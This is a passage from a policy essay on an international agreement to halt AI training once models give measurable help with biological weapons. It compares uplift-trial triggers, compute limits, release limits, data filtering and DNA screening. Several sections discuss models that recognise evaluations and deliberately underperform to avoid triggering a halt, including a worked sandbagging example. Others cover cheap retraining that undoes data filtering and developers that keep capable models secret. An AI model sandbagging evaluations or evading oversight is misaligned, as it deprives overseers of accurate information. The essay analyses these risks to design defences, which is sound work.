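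Negotiators would have to choose the size of the allowance by judgement, as with any numerical threshold in biology, and they shouldn't present it as the point where danger begins. They would also have to test the best closed models before signing, in case one had already reached that limit.

### A specimen clause

The clause below is an invented example. It uses a cumulative allowance because that is the easiest of the three steps to express in numbers. Several of its features, including criteria set in advance and a control group without AI, come from Gupta and colleagues' study of attack planning.

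| Part of the clause | Specimen terms |
|---|---|
| Baseline date | 1 December 2026, for an agreement that the parties sign in July 2027 |
| Reference models | Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Beam. Inspectors keep copies and remove their refusals under secure conditions |
| Exercise | A harmless task that stands in for the main stages of weapons work. The parties fix it before testing any model |
| Participants | 1,200 people with undergraduate science degrees, in three random groups of 400 |
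| Group 1 | The internet, with AI models blocked |
| Group 2 | The internet and the reference models |
| Group 3 | The internet, the reference models and the new model without its refusals |
| Limit | 15 more successes per hundred in group 3 than in group 2 |
| Margin of error | The trigger fires if the top of the 90% confidence interval reaches 15 |
| When to test | Before a developer uses a new model internally. A missing test counts as a positive result |
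| Who decides | Nine evaluators: three American, three Chinese and three from other parties. Seven votes can void a faulty trial. Nobody votes on whether to halt |
| What stops | All parties stop every training run above 10²⁵ operations, and further training of any model already above that size. Existing models stay in service, and the new model's weights stay closed |
| How work restarts | A repeat trial under improved defences gives a result below the limit, or all parties agree on a new limit. New open-weight releases do not end the halt |

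Group 1's results don't enter the calculation, but they are needed to measure how much help is already public. The parties would publish them so that nobody mistook accepting the baseline for finding it safe. The results would also show if the exercise had become too easy. If 60 people in 100 could finish it with the internet alone, it would no longer resemble the difficult parts of weapons work.

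Inspectors have to test the model without refusals because developers can sell the same model with different safeguards, as OpenAI does with Astra and Rosalind. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a similar pair, with Fable as the more restricted version for the general public. Safeguards can also change without new training. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in early testing, Anthropic recorded about 40% fewer blocked biology requests with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, though it considered the new safeguards just as robust. A test of the public version could therefore give a different result each time the developer adjusted its safeguards.

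Two invented models, Alder and Birch, show how the clause would work. Let B be the success rate with the reference models, C the rate with the new model added, and n the number of people in each group. The trigger depends on:

top of interval = (C − B) + 1.645 × √(C(1 − C)/n + B(1 − B)/n)

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Successes per hundred with the internet alone | 10 | 10 |
| With the reference models | 30 | 30 |
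| With the new model as well | 36 | 41 |
| Measured increase over the reference models | 6 | 11 |
| 90% confidence interval | 0.5 to 11.5 | 5.5 to 16.5 |
| Result | Training continues | All parties halt |

Alder provides some uplift, but its trial shows that an increase of 15 is very unlikely, so the developers continue training. Birch's measured increase is also below 15, but it fires the trigger because the trial was too small to rule out an increase of that size. With groups of 400, a measured increase of about 9.5 is enough to fire the trigger.

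Because the baseline is frozen, developers could not avoid a halt by spreading the same progress over many small releases. An open-weight model from a hold-out would neither start nor stop a halt, since inspectors would test only the parties' models and the reference list would never change. The parties would have to decide separately what to do if a hold-out passed them.

### Results near the limit

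Any margin of error leaves some chance of a mistake. Under the specimen rule, a model whose true increase was exactly 15 would fail to fire the trigger about one time in 20. A model whose true increase was 6, like Alder's, would cause an unnecessary halt about one time in seven. The parties could make unnecessary halts rarer by testing more people. With 1,600 in each group, a model like Alder would almost never fire the trigger by chance.

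This gives developers an unusual reason to support good tests. If the inspectors had put only 100 people in each group, Alder's interval would have reached 16.9 and everyone would have had to stop training. A developer that believed its model was harmless would want a large trial. If the parties instead required proof that a model exceeded the limit, a small trial would suit the developer better.

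Developers could also repeat the trial until they liked the result. A model exactly at the limit would have about a 23% chance of passing at least one of five trials. The agreement would have to require that each trial be registered in advance and that the results of any repeats be combined.

The size of the trial is a more serious problem. The clause requires nearly eight times as many people as the virology trial described above, and previous studies of attack planning were even smaller than that trial. Gupta and colleagues cite a RAND study with 15 teams, which found no significant difference between plans written with and without a language model. Inspectors could save effort by testing several new models at once against the same two comparison groups. They might also use a written or computer-based exercise for routine testing and reserve laboratory work for models that came close to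 the limit, although this would bring back the weaknesses of written tests.

Some models may also recognise that they are being tested. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said they suspected an evaluation more often than any other recent Claude model did, and that Anthropic thinks this makes their behaviour in ordinary use harder to predict. Anthropic's *Risk Report* lists as a limitation of its work that such awareness may be more common than the company believes. Suspicion alone does not show that a model is hiding its abilities. But in Anthropic's biology tests of Mythos 5.1, even a version without safety training occasionally refused or did worse on a small share of dual-use or harmful tasks.

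The specimen's margin of error allows for a little deliberate underperformance. Suppose a model can raise the success rate from 30 to 45 percent, but gives no extra help to one participant in five because it detects a likely test. The measured rate would be 42 percent, and the trigger would still fire. If the model withheld extra help from half the participants, the rate would be 37.5 percent, the top of the interval for the increase would be about 13 points, and training would continue. Two methods might help, though neither is certain to work. Inspectors could use a harmless exercise that looks like ordinary laboratory work. The model should be less likely to flag this as a test than questions about pathogens. Inspectors could also train a copy of the model on similar tasks and see whether its performance rose much more than practice would explain.

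### Crossing the line in private

A closed developer could reach the limit long before anyone outside knew. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that it had built Model 2, which was more capable than Mythos 5 and which it planned to use only inside the company. The disclosure covered events up to mid-July, so its information was already a month old. According to thezvi, METR later tested an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. Testing only released models can therefore miss the most capable ones.

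A secret model helps outside attackers less than a public one, provided nobody steals it, but it would still undermine the agreement. The developer could use it to build the next model, and a rival government that found out would doubt every later assurance. The specimen therefore requires a test before internal use. The embedded evaluators that Dario Amodei has proposed would help enforce this. Mathur reports that Amodei wants them to have the same kind of access as employees, and wants developers to assess risks before deploying a new frontier model internally. Such evaluators would notice an unreported model much more easily than inspectors who visited twice a year.

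Even evaluators working inside a company would rely on the company to disclose all its computers. A state could secretly train a model in a military facility where no evaluator worked, and probably only intelligence on chips and electricity use would reveal it. The specimen trigger doesn't solve this problem, and neither does any other trigger that starts with a test of the model.

### The charge of accepting each failure

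Critics could also object that the proposal rewards failure. Open-weight models have already spread help with weapons that many people wanted to keep from the public, and the parties would respond by calling it the baseline. If the next increment spread too, they could call that the baseline and promise to stop at the one after it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called a similar process the normalisation of deviance in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. Engineers had seen hot gas damage the seals on earlier flights, and because those flights landed safely, they came to treat the damage as acceptable.

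A next-increment trigger does not automatically prevent this. The best protection is to make the baseline hard to change, and the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons offers a precedent. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries qualified: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. The treaty recognized that these five had nuclear weapons and barred its other members from acquiring them.

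The Non-Proliferation Treaty's cutoff date for nuclear-weapon states has never moved. India tested a device in 1974, and Pakistan and North Korea did so later. The parties could not undo those tests, but they did not recognize any of the three as a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty. South Africa dismantled a small arsenal and joined in 1991 as a state without nuclear weapons. A next-increment agreement could likewise treat a later open-weight release as a breach or an act by an outsider, without adding the model to the reference list.

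The negotiators also chose a date about 18 months before the treaty opened for signature, so that no government could rush to test a bomb in order to qualify. The specimen clause copies this by setting its baseline date before signature. If the baseline date were the day of signature, a developer could publish a stronger model the week before, raising the reference level and leaving itself more room for later training.

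The comparison fails in several ways, though. The treaty accepted the arsenals of five governments, each of which controlled its own weapons and could be deterred from using them or persuaded to reduce them. Anyone can hold a copy of an open-weight model, including the people the agreement is meant to stop. The treaty also obliges its members to pursue disarmament in good faith, but no equivalent promise could recover weights that have already been downloaded. Accepting the models already released is therefore a bigger concession than accepting those arsenals was, even if a single model is far less dangerous than a single warhead.

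The treaty also let the five countries keep adding to their stocks, and the world's total of nuclear warheads nearly doubled between the late 1960s and the mid-1980s. A training halt would bind the leaders as well as everyone else, which is fairer but would require more from the states whose consent matters most. A government can hardly dispute whether a nuclear explosion took place, but the specimen's evidence would be a difference between two groups of volunteers, with a margin of error that lawyers and scientists could argue over for months.

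### Limiting computing power instead

The parties could avoid that argument by limiting the computation used for training instead of measuring uplift. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt of this kind. All four authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop the development of AI much smarter than people. Their draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in monitored facilities.

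The limit on chips helps enforce the limit on training. A person running 16 such chips at half their peak speed would need roughly two to four years to reach 10²⁴ operations, depending on the numerical precision. Inspectors could therefore concentrate on large facilities and the supply of new chips. They would not have to recruit 1,200 volunteers or judge whether a model was hiding its abilities.

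This proposal also accepts existing models, since people could keep using current AI. But it is stricter about new models than the specimen clause. Scher and colleagues estimate that developers used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10²⁴ to train gpt-oss-120b. Both exceed the proposed threshold, so a developer could not train another model on that scale, even if it gave no more help with weapons than existing models do. The specimen clause would allow any number of such models and stop only those that gave more help.

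Negotiators would still have to argue about where to set the limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements or ways of verifying them. Four give computing limits, and the point at which they would ban a training run ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold difference. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, reports that researchers disagree about whether to count the computing used to refine a model after its main training or to run it. Scher and colleagues' draft would ban refinement separately, at 10²³ operations.

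Computing is also only a rough guide to danger. According to the review, the link between computing and capability is an observed pattern rather than a scientific law, so some researchers would combine several measures. The link may be especially weak in biology. A specialised model for predicting protein structures can need far less computing than a general chatbot, and a small model with the right data might help an expert more than a large one without it. A compute limit could therefore miss some models that are relevant to weapons and ban many that aren't.

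A fixed limit would also allow more capable models as training methods improved. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, then after two years a legal run of 10²⁴ operations would produce a model as good as one that needs 9 × 10²⁴ today. That is more than Scher and colleagues' estimate for either DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120b. They expect this problem and would also restrict research into better methods, but inspectors would find that research much harder to monitor than chips.

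For parties concerned mainly with weapons, the compute limit's greatest advantage is that it would work before anyone had agreed on how to measure uplift. Scher and colleagues argue for a halt mainly because they fear losing control of AI, but they note that it would also reduce misuse and that people who do not share that fear may support it for other reasons. Governments could adopt a compute limit with biological weapons as their stated reason and check it with trials like the specimen's. If a model trained below the limit nearly used up the allowance, they would know the limit was too high.

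## Stopping training compared with restricting release

Under a compute limit, the parties would not have to measure uplift, but like any training halt, the limit would also block models that terrorists might never have been able to use. Since a model can only help people who have access to it, the parties could instead let training continue and restrict access to the resulting models, which would sacrifice far less if it worked.

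### The case for controlling access

An attacker needs both a capable model and materials. Limits on release make the model harder to get, and checks on laboratory suppliers do the same for the materials. A halt prevents the model from existing, so it also deprives the hospitals, drug companies and programmers who would have used it safely. Access control can be much more selective. For example, OpenAI offers GPT-6 Astra and GPT-Rosalind-6 on different terms, although both use the same weights.

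Nobody appears to have made this argument against a weapons-uplift halt specifically, but its main points have been published. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, points out that pathogens and toxins can already cause harm without AI, and recommends intervening at several points on the path to that harm. Controls on materials would therefore also work against attackers who never use AI. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk* also favours starting with the physical pathway. Its author worries that blanket or permanent limits on model access could concentrate power and make society less resilient, and prefers to give defenders access first.

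### Where access control can fail

Thieves can still steal the weights of a closed model. Suppose five developers each hold a dangerous closed model, and each has a 5% chance a year of losing it to thieves. The chance of at least one theft within three years is about 54%. A theft would not necessarily help terrorists, because a spy agency that stole a model would have good reason to keep it to itself. If thieves published one stolen model in five, the chance that one became public within three years would be about 14%. Nobody knows the real rates. A halt would prevent the theft only of models that nobody has trained yet, so existing weights would need better security with or without one.

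When a developer is committed to publishing its weights, deciding to train a model almost amounts to deciding to release it. A government could still intervene between training and release, much as DeepSeek's committee now reviews the company's strongest models. But a frontier training run occupies a large computing cluster for weeks or months, whereas one employee can upload the finished weights in hours. Inspectors who discover a forbidden training run can stop it partway through, but by the time they discover a forbidden upload, it is too late to prevent the release.

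Because release is irreversible, a mistaken release is also much worse than a mistaken delay. Restricting release and halting training are both reversible, since a developer can later publish a closed model or resume training. The irreversibility of release therefore favours a halt only if the parties doubt that a finished model would stay closed.

The alternatives differ in whether they affect people who already have capable weights.

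| Measure | Effect on people using weights already released | Effect on future models |
|---|---|---|
| Ban or delay on releasing weights | None | Stronger weights stay private, at least for longer |
| Filtering of training data | None | Dangerous knowledge is missing until someone restores it |
| Managed access to models and data | None on the models they have, though they may lack data for retraining them | Only vetted people get the riskiest models |
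| Screening of DNA orders | Suppliers check their orders | The same checks, whichever model the customer used |
| Outbreak detection and response | An attack does less harm | An attack does less harm |
| Training halt | None, except more time for defences | Stronger models do not appear while it lasts |

### Limits on releasing weights

A release limit can last until a developer meets some condition, or for a fixed period. *Beyond the Binary* proposes tiers of openness, in which a developer would earn a wider release by showing that the model is safe in the setting where people will use it. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* argues against publishing models above a certain capability while biological defences are weak, but predicts that the danger will disappear at some much higher level of defensive technology.

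Delaying the release of model weights would have different effects from banning release above a capability threshold. If open-weight models normally match closed ones after four months, keeping finished weights private for a year would lengthen the lag to sixteen months. Defenders would gain twelve months at each level of capability, but every level would still become public. A ban could hold a capability back for much longer, provided that evaluators could tell which models were above the threshold. The threshold would need to be higher than what is already public for the ban to keep anything from misusers.

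If all the main open-weight developers complied, either rule would greatly reduce the need for a halt. But the leading closed models are American and many of the strongest open-weight ones are Chinese, so a release ban would require Chinese companies to change how they do business while their American rivals carried on training and selling access. Beijing might consider a halt fairer because it would stop training in both countries, although it would also preserve the American lead.

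### The 2026 dispute over open weights

The two sides argued publicly about release limits in July 2026. The release of Kimi K3 had alarmed Silicon Valley, and the Trump administration was weighing action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of distillation, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). On July 24 a group of companies replied with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The letter had 77 signatories by July 27, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter*, and more than 270 by August 3. OpenAI signed after the letter first appeared, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), but Anthropic did not sign.

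The signatories concede that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. They oppose a ban because defenders need models comparable to their attackers', and because many outside teams can examine an open model and find its flaws. They also argue that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", so relying on a few of them would create single points of failure. They want protections tied to demonstrated harms.

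The best evidence for their argument about defenders is that Hugging Face used an open-weight model to investigate the July attack after closed models had refused to help. Their point about breaches also means the theft argument partly supports open release. If criminals can steal closed models or get past their filters, keeping the weights private may deprive honest users more reliably than it deprives criminals. Open weights also help evaluators. Reflection could test twelve other models itself because anyone can download them.

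But the letter's example of defence is cybersecurity, and it does not mention biological weapons. A programmer can use the same model to find a flaw and to write the patch, sometimes on the same day. In his answer, which Anthropic published on July 27, Amodei worries that biology will be different, because a sufficiently capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* summarises a RAND analysis that also concluded biology favours the attacker. The defenders' one remaining advantage was better funding, infrastructure and access to science. Open models could help poorer laboratories keep that advantage, but would give attackers some of the same help.

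Amodei proposed keeping advanced chips from China, acting against large-scale distillation, and requiring every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to be tested before release. He did not ask for a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese open-weight models would protect nobody, because such a rule is unlikely to affect terrorists. Pre-release testing would work only if China took part, which he thinks may be possible because preventing AI-assisted biological weapons is in China's interest too.

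The strongest part of his answer is that it leaves the disputed question to evidence, which the letter's signatories also say they want. He does not say what should happen to an open model that fails its test. Testing before release has little purpose unless a bad result can prevent the release, so in practice his proposal would probably become a release limit with a threshold. Both sides have money at stake, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia, which signed the letter, sells chips to people who run open ones.

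The Counterfactual's *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* considers what the United States should do if open-weight models turn out to be too dangerous, which neither Amodei's answer nor the letter sets out. It describes four classes of intervention. All except Level 4 would apply only if the government concluded that open-weight models posed an unacceptable risk, for example after standardised tests of dangerous capabilities. The author hopes that safeguards will improve enough for the government never to need them.

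Making the measures conditional avoids restricting harmless models, but it creates the same timing problem as a halt trigger. If officials reach their conclusion by testing a published model, they can no longer withhold it and can only act on its successors. The author thinks the best open-weight models are Chinese, and the US government cannot directly stop a Chinese company from publishing weights in China.

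### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

Developers could instead publish models that never learned the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether this protection survives when users retrain a model. They used a multi-stage filter to remove text on dual-use biology, which can serve both research and weapons, and trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models on the rest. The filtered models did badly on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological threats, but their general abilities were unaffected.

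Earlier methods try to remove knowledge or teach refusal after a model's main training, and a few dozen steps of hostile retraining usually defeated them. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of such retraining on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words), roughly the text of 3,000 books. Stephen Casper said in a University of Oxford statement that the resulting model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training.

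That claim now looks too strong. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimated that one retraining run of that size takes close to ten hours on a single advanced chip and costs about $50. The attacker would also need a suitable collection of texts and the skill to train a model, which for many people would be greater obstacles than the money. O'Brien and colleagues themselves found that filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied by a user or a search tool. Filtering therefore gives the least protection where the information is already online.

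Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, ran a similar experiment on models that work with proteins instead of text. These models are much smaller than chatbots, and developers usually publish their weights. The researchers removed viral proteins from the training data and tested how well the models predicted the effects of mutations. Between the smallest model and the largest, which had 3 billion parameters, the filtered models made 99% of the normal improvement on non-viral proteins but only 36% on viral ones. But retraining on the missing proteins restored the lost ability, and cost no more than about $80 for the largest model. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) had warned that attackers might recover filtered abilities this way.

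A newer method makes recovery harder. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models on filtered text while repeatedly pushing them away from the unwanted knowledge. Restoring that knowledge then took over 20 times as much text as it did after filtering alone. The experiment used ordinary medical knowledge and a 1-billion-parameter model. If the same factor applied to the $50 run, the cost would rise to about $1,000, which might put off a casual misuser but not a funded group.

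The Counterfactual describes such methods as promising but early, and tested only at small scale. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is about 17 times as large as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger protein models cost more to restore, so filtering may be more durable in large language models than these prices suggest. If filtering became durable enough, developers could keep training and publishing models that added little weapons uplift. There would then be much less need for a halt, although a hold-out would not have to filter its training data.

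### Managed access to models and data

Managed access means giving a risky model only to people whose identity and purpose someone has checked. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, proposes sorting specialised biological tools by risk, with criteria for legitimate users and ways to verify them. Maiwald and colleagues describe a training technique that would suit managed access well because it confines dangerous knowledge to a small part of a model. The developer can give trusted users the full model and remove that part from the version released to everyone else.

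Steph Guerra would extend the idea to data. She told Axios that drug companies already restrict many of their tools and datasets, and that open ones from universities and research institutes worry her more. She wants tiered access so that only legitimate scientists get the data most open to misuse. Restricting new datasets could help even with models already released, because attackers would not have that data to retrain them. It would not help with datasets that are already public, which are as hard to recall as weights.

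Managed access removes most of the argument for a halt if the dangerous capability is confined to tools that few people need. It is a weaker alternative to a halt for a general model that millions of people use to write software and that also contains a lot of virology knowledge, because admitting more users makes it more likely that one of them is dangerous.

### Screening DNA orders

Screening orders for synthetic DNA works whichever AI model a customer has used. Manufacturers compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who is buying. On November 5, 2026, the White House made this compulsory for part of the market. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone who receives federal money for life-sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that print them, from certified suppliers.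 These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA), verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years.

The new policy is much stricter than the 2024 framework it replaced. New benchtop machines must reject any job that an approved screening system has not authorised. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set the standards and test suppliers, who could previously certify themselves. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

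*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reported the reactions of three American scientists. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted whether NIST would get enough money to do the work. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the policy but considered parts of the wording vague and the minimum length a weakness. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the policy applies only in the United States, covers only new benchtop machines and does not address other ways of modifying DNA.

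The largest gap is that private buyers are exempt. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes a June letter in which the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI asked Congress to make screening compulsory. Bills in both chambers would extend the requirement to the whole American market. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, notes that Britain, the European Union and New Zealand have their own initiatives. She thinks that foreign suppliers may adopt American rules even without a treaty, to keep selling in the United States.

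In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) of the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio hope that more than 80% of suppliers will screen both orders and customers by 2030. Even if this target is met, up to one supplier in five might still ship without proper checks, so they also want attackers to be unable to tell which ones.

AI can also weaken screening. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* describes a 2025 study in which some protein sequences redesigned by AI got past suppliers' screening software in computer tests. Companies fixed the flaw before the study appeared, and nobody showed that the designs would have been dangerous. But Kimi K3's results on Reflection's small test of the same kind suggest that screening software will need constant updates. Screening can reduce the biological harm from models already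 released, which a halt cannot do, but it does nothing against chemical weapons, so it cannot replace a halt meant to cover both kinds of weapon.

### RAND's layered defence

No single measure on this list is reliable, and RAND (2026) recommends using many of them together. Its August report, *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, proposes nine measures, none of which is a training halt. Three restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools, including safeguards for open models and managed access. One extends screening to more products and customers. Three are meant to deter attackers through early warning of outbreaks, the ability to identify who is responsible, and a rapid response. The last two monitor how people use AI models and share warning signs between companies and governments.

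RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (Guerra, 2026) concentrates on disasters at least ten times as large as the COVID-19 pandemic. It recommends different defences for different attackers. Someone with little money or skill may give up if they cannot get materials or information. A well-funded group or a state can get around those barriers, so defenders have to make an attack more expensive or more likely to be detected. Detection worked poorly in at least one recent case. The Counterfactual describes an illegal laboratory in Las Vegas that the police and the FBI raided in January 2026. The authorities had known since 2023 that a similar laboratory in California might have a link to the city, but they found the Las Vegas laboratory only after a separate tip.

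Screening and outbreak response affect people who use existing open-weight models, while access controls and monitoring mostly affect models that companies still control. Layered defenses therefore provide some protection against the uplift already available. They also reduce the value of a halt, since further uplift does less harm when other obstacles remain. But RAND warns that some of the measures will take years to build and that several lose their effect if the United States acts alone.

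A new model can also weaken several layers of defence at once. Guerra lists help with getting round biosecurity controls as a separate kind of AI risk, alongside help with making weapons and designing new ones. If a new model reduced the share of attempts stopped by each of four independent safeguards from 50% to 30%, the share getting past all four would rise from about 6% to about 24%. A modest loss at every layer can therefore undo much of the benefit of having several. Even a country with good defences has reason to care how capable the next model is.

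### When a halt adds something

The parties would gain little from a training halt if developers could keep their weights secure, every important open-weight developer obeyed a release limit, and tests could reliably show which models were safe to publish. The parties could then let training continue and still keep further weapons uplift from the public. If the tests were unreliable, keeping all new models closed would still be less drastic than not training them.

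A halt becomes more useful if closed models are likely to leak, or if governments can verify limits on training but not on publication. The second condition is plausible because large clusters are easier to find than files. A government might be unable to stop a determined developer from publishing a finished model, but it could deny that developer the chips to train one. In both cases, the halt has to include the developers who would otherwise publish.

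A release limit also does not stop a government from building a model for its own weapons programme. Amodei is most concerned that an authoritarian state could build the most powerful models and use them for military superiority or repression. He points out that the most dangerous model might be trained in secret and given only to the Chinese military and security services. A state that wanted biological weapons could use a private model in the same way, though they are not his main subject there. Only a limit on training would keep a stronger model from such a state, and it would work only if inspectors could find the secret training run.

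Release limits may not secure enough time to build defences. The American screening policy takes full effect in October 2027, and Sentinel Bio's targets are for 2030. A ban on publishing stronger weights, if nobody broke it, would protect the time until then as well as a halt would. If the parties thought one serious breach before 2030 was likely, they would have a good reason to stop training until better defences were in place.

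The parties could also continue training under a release limit and agree that all of them would stop if one of them published weights above the limit, or if a thief stole and published such weights. The halt would come too late to contain that model, but it would keep stronger ones from following while the parties repaired their security. This trigger would also be easier to verify than a small difference between two groups of volunteers, because anyone could download the model and test it. The parties would still need to agree in advance on what counted as above the limit, and a thief could trigger the halt on purpose.
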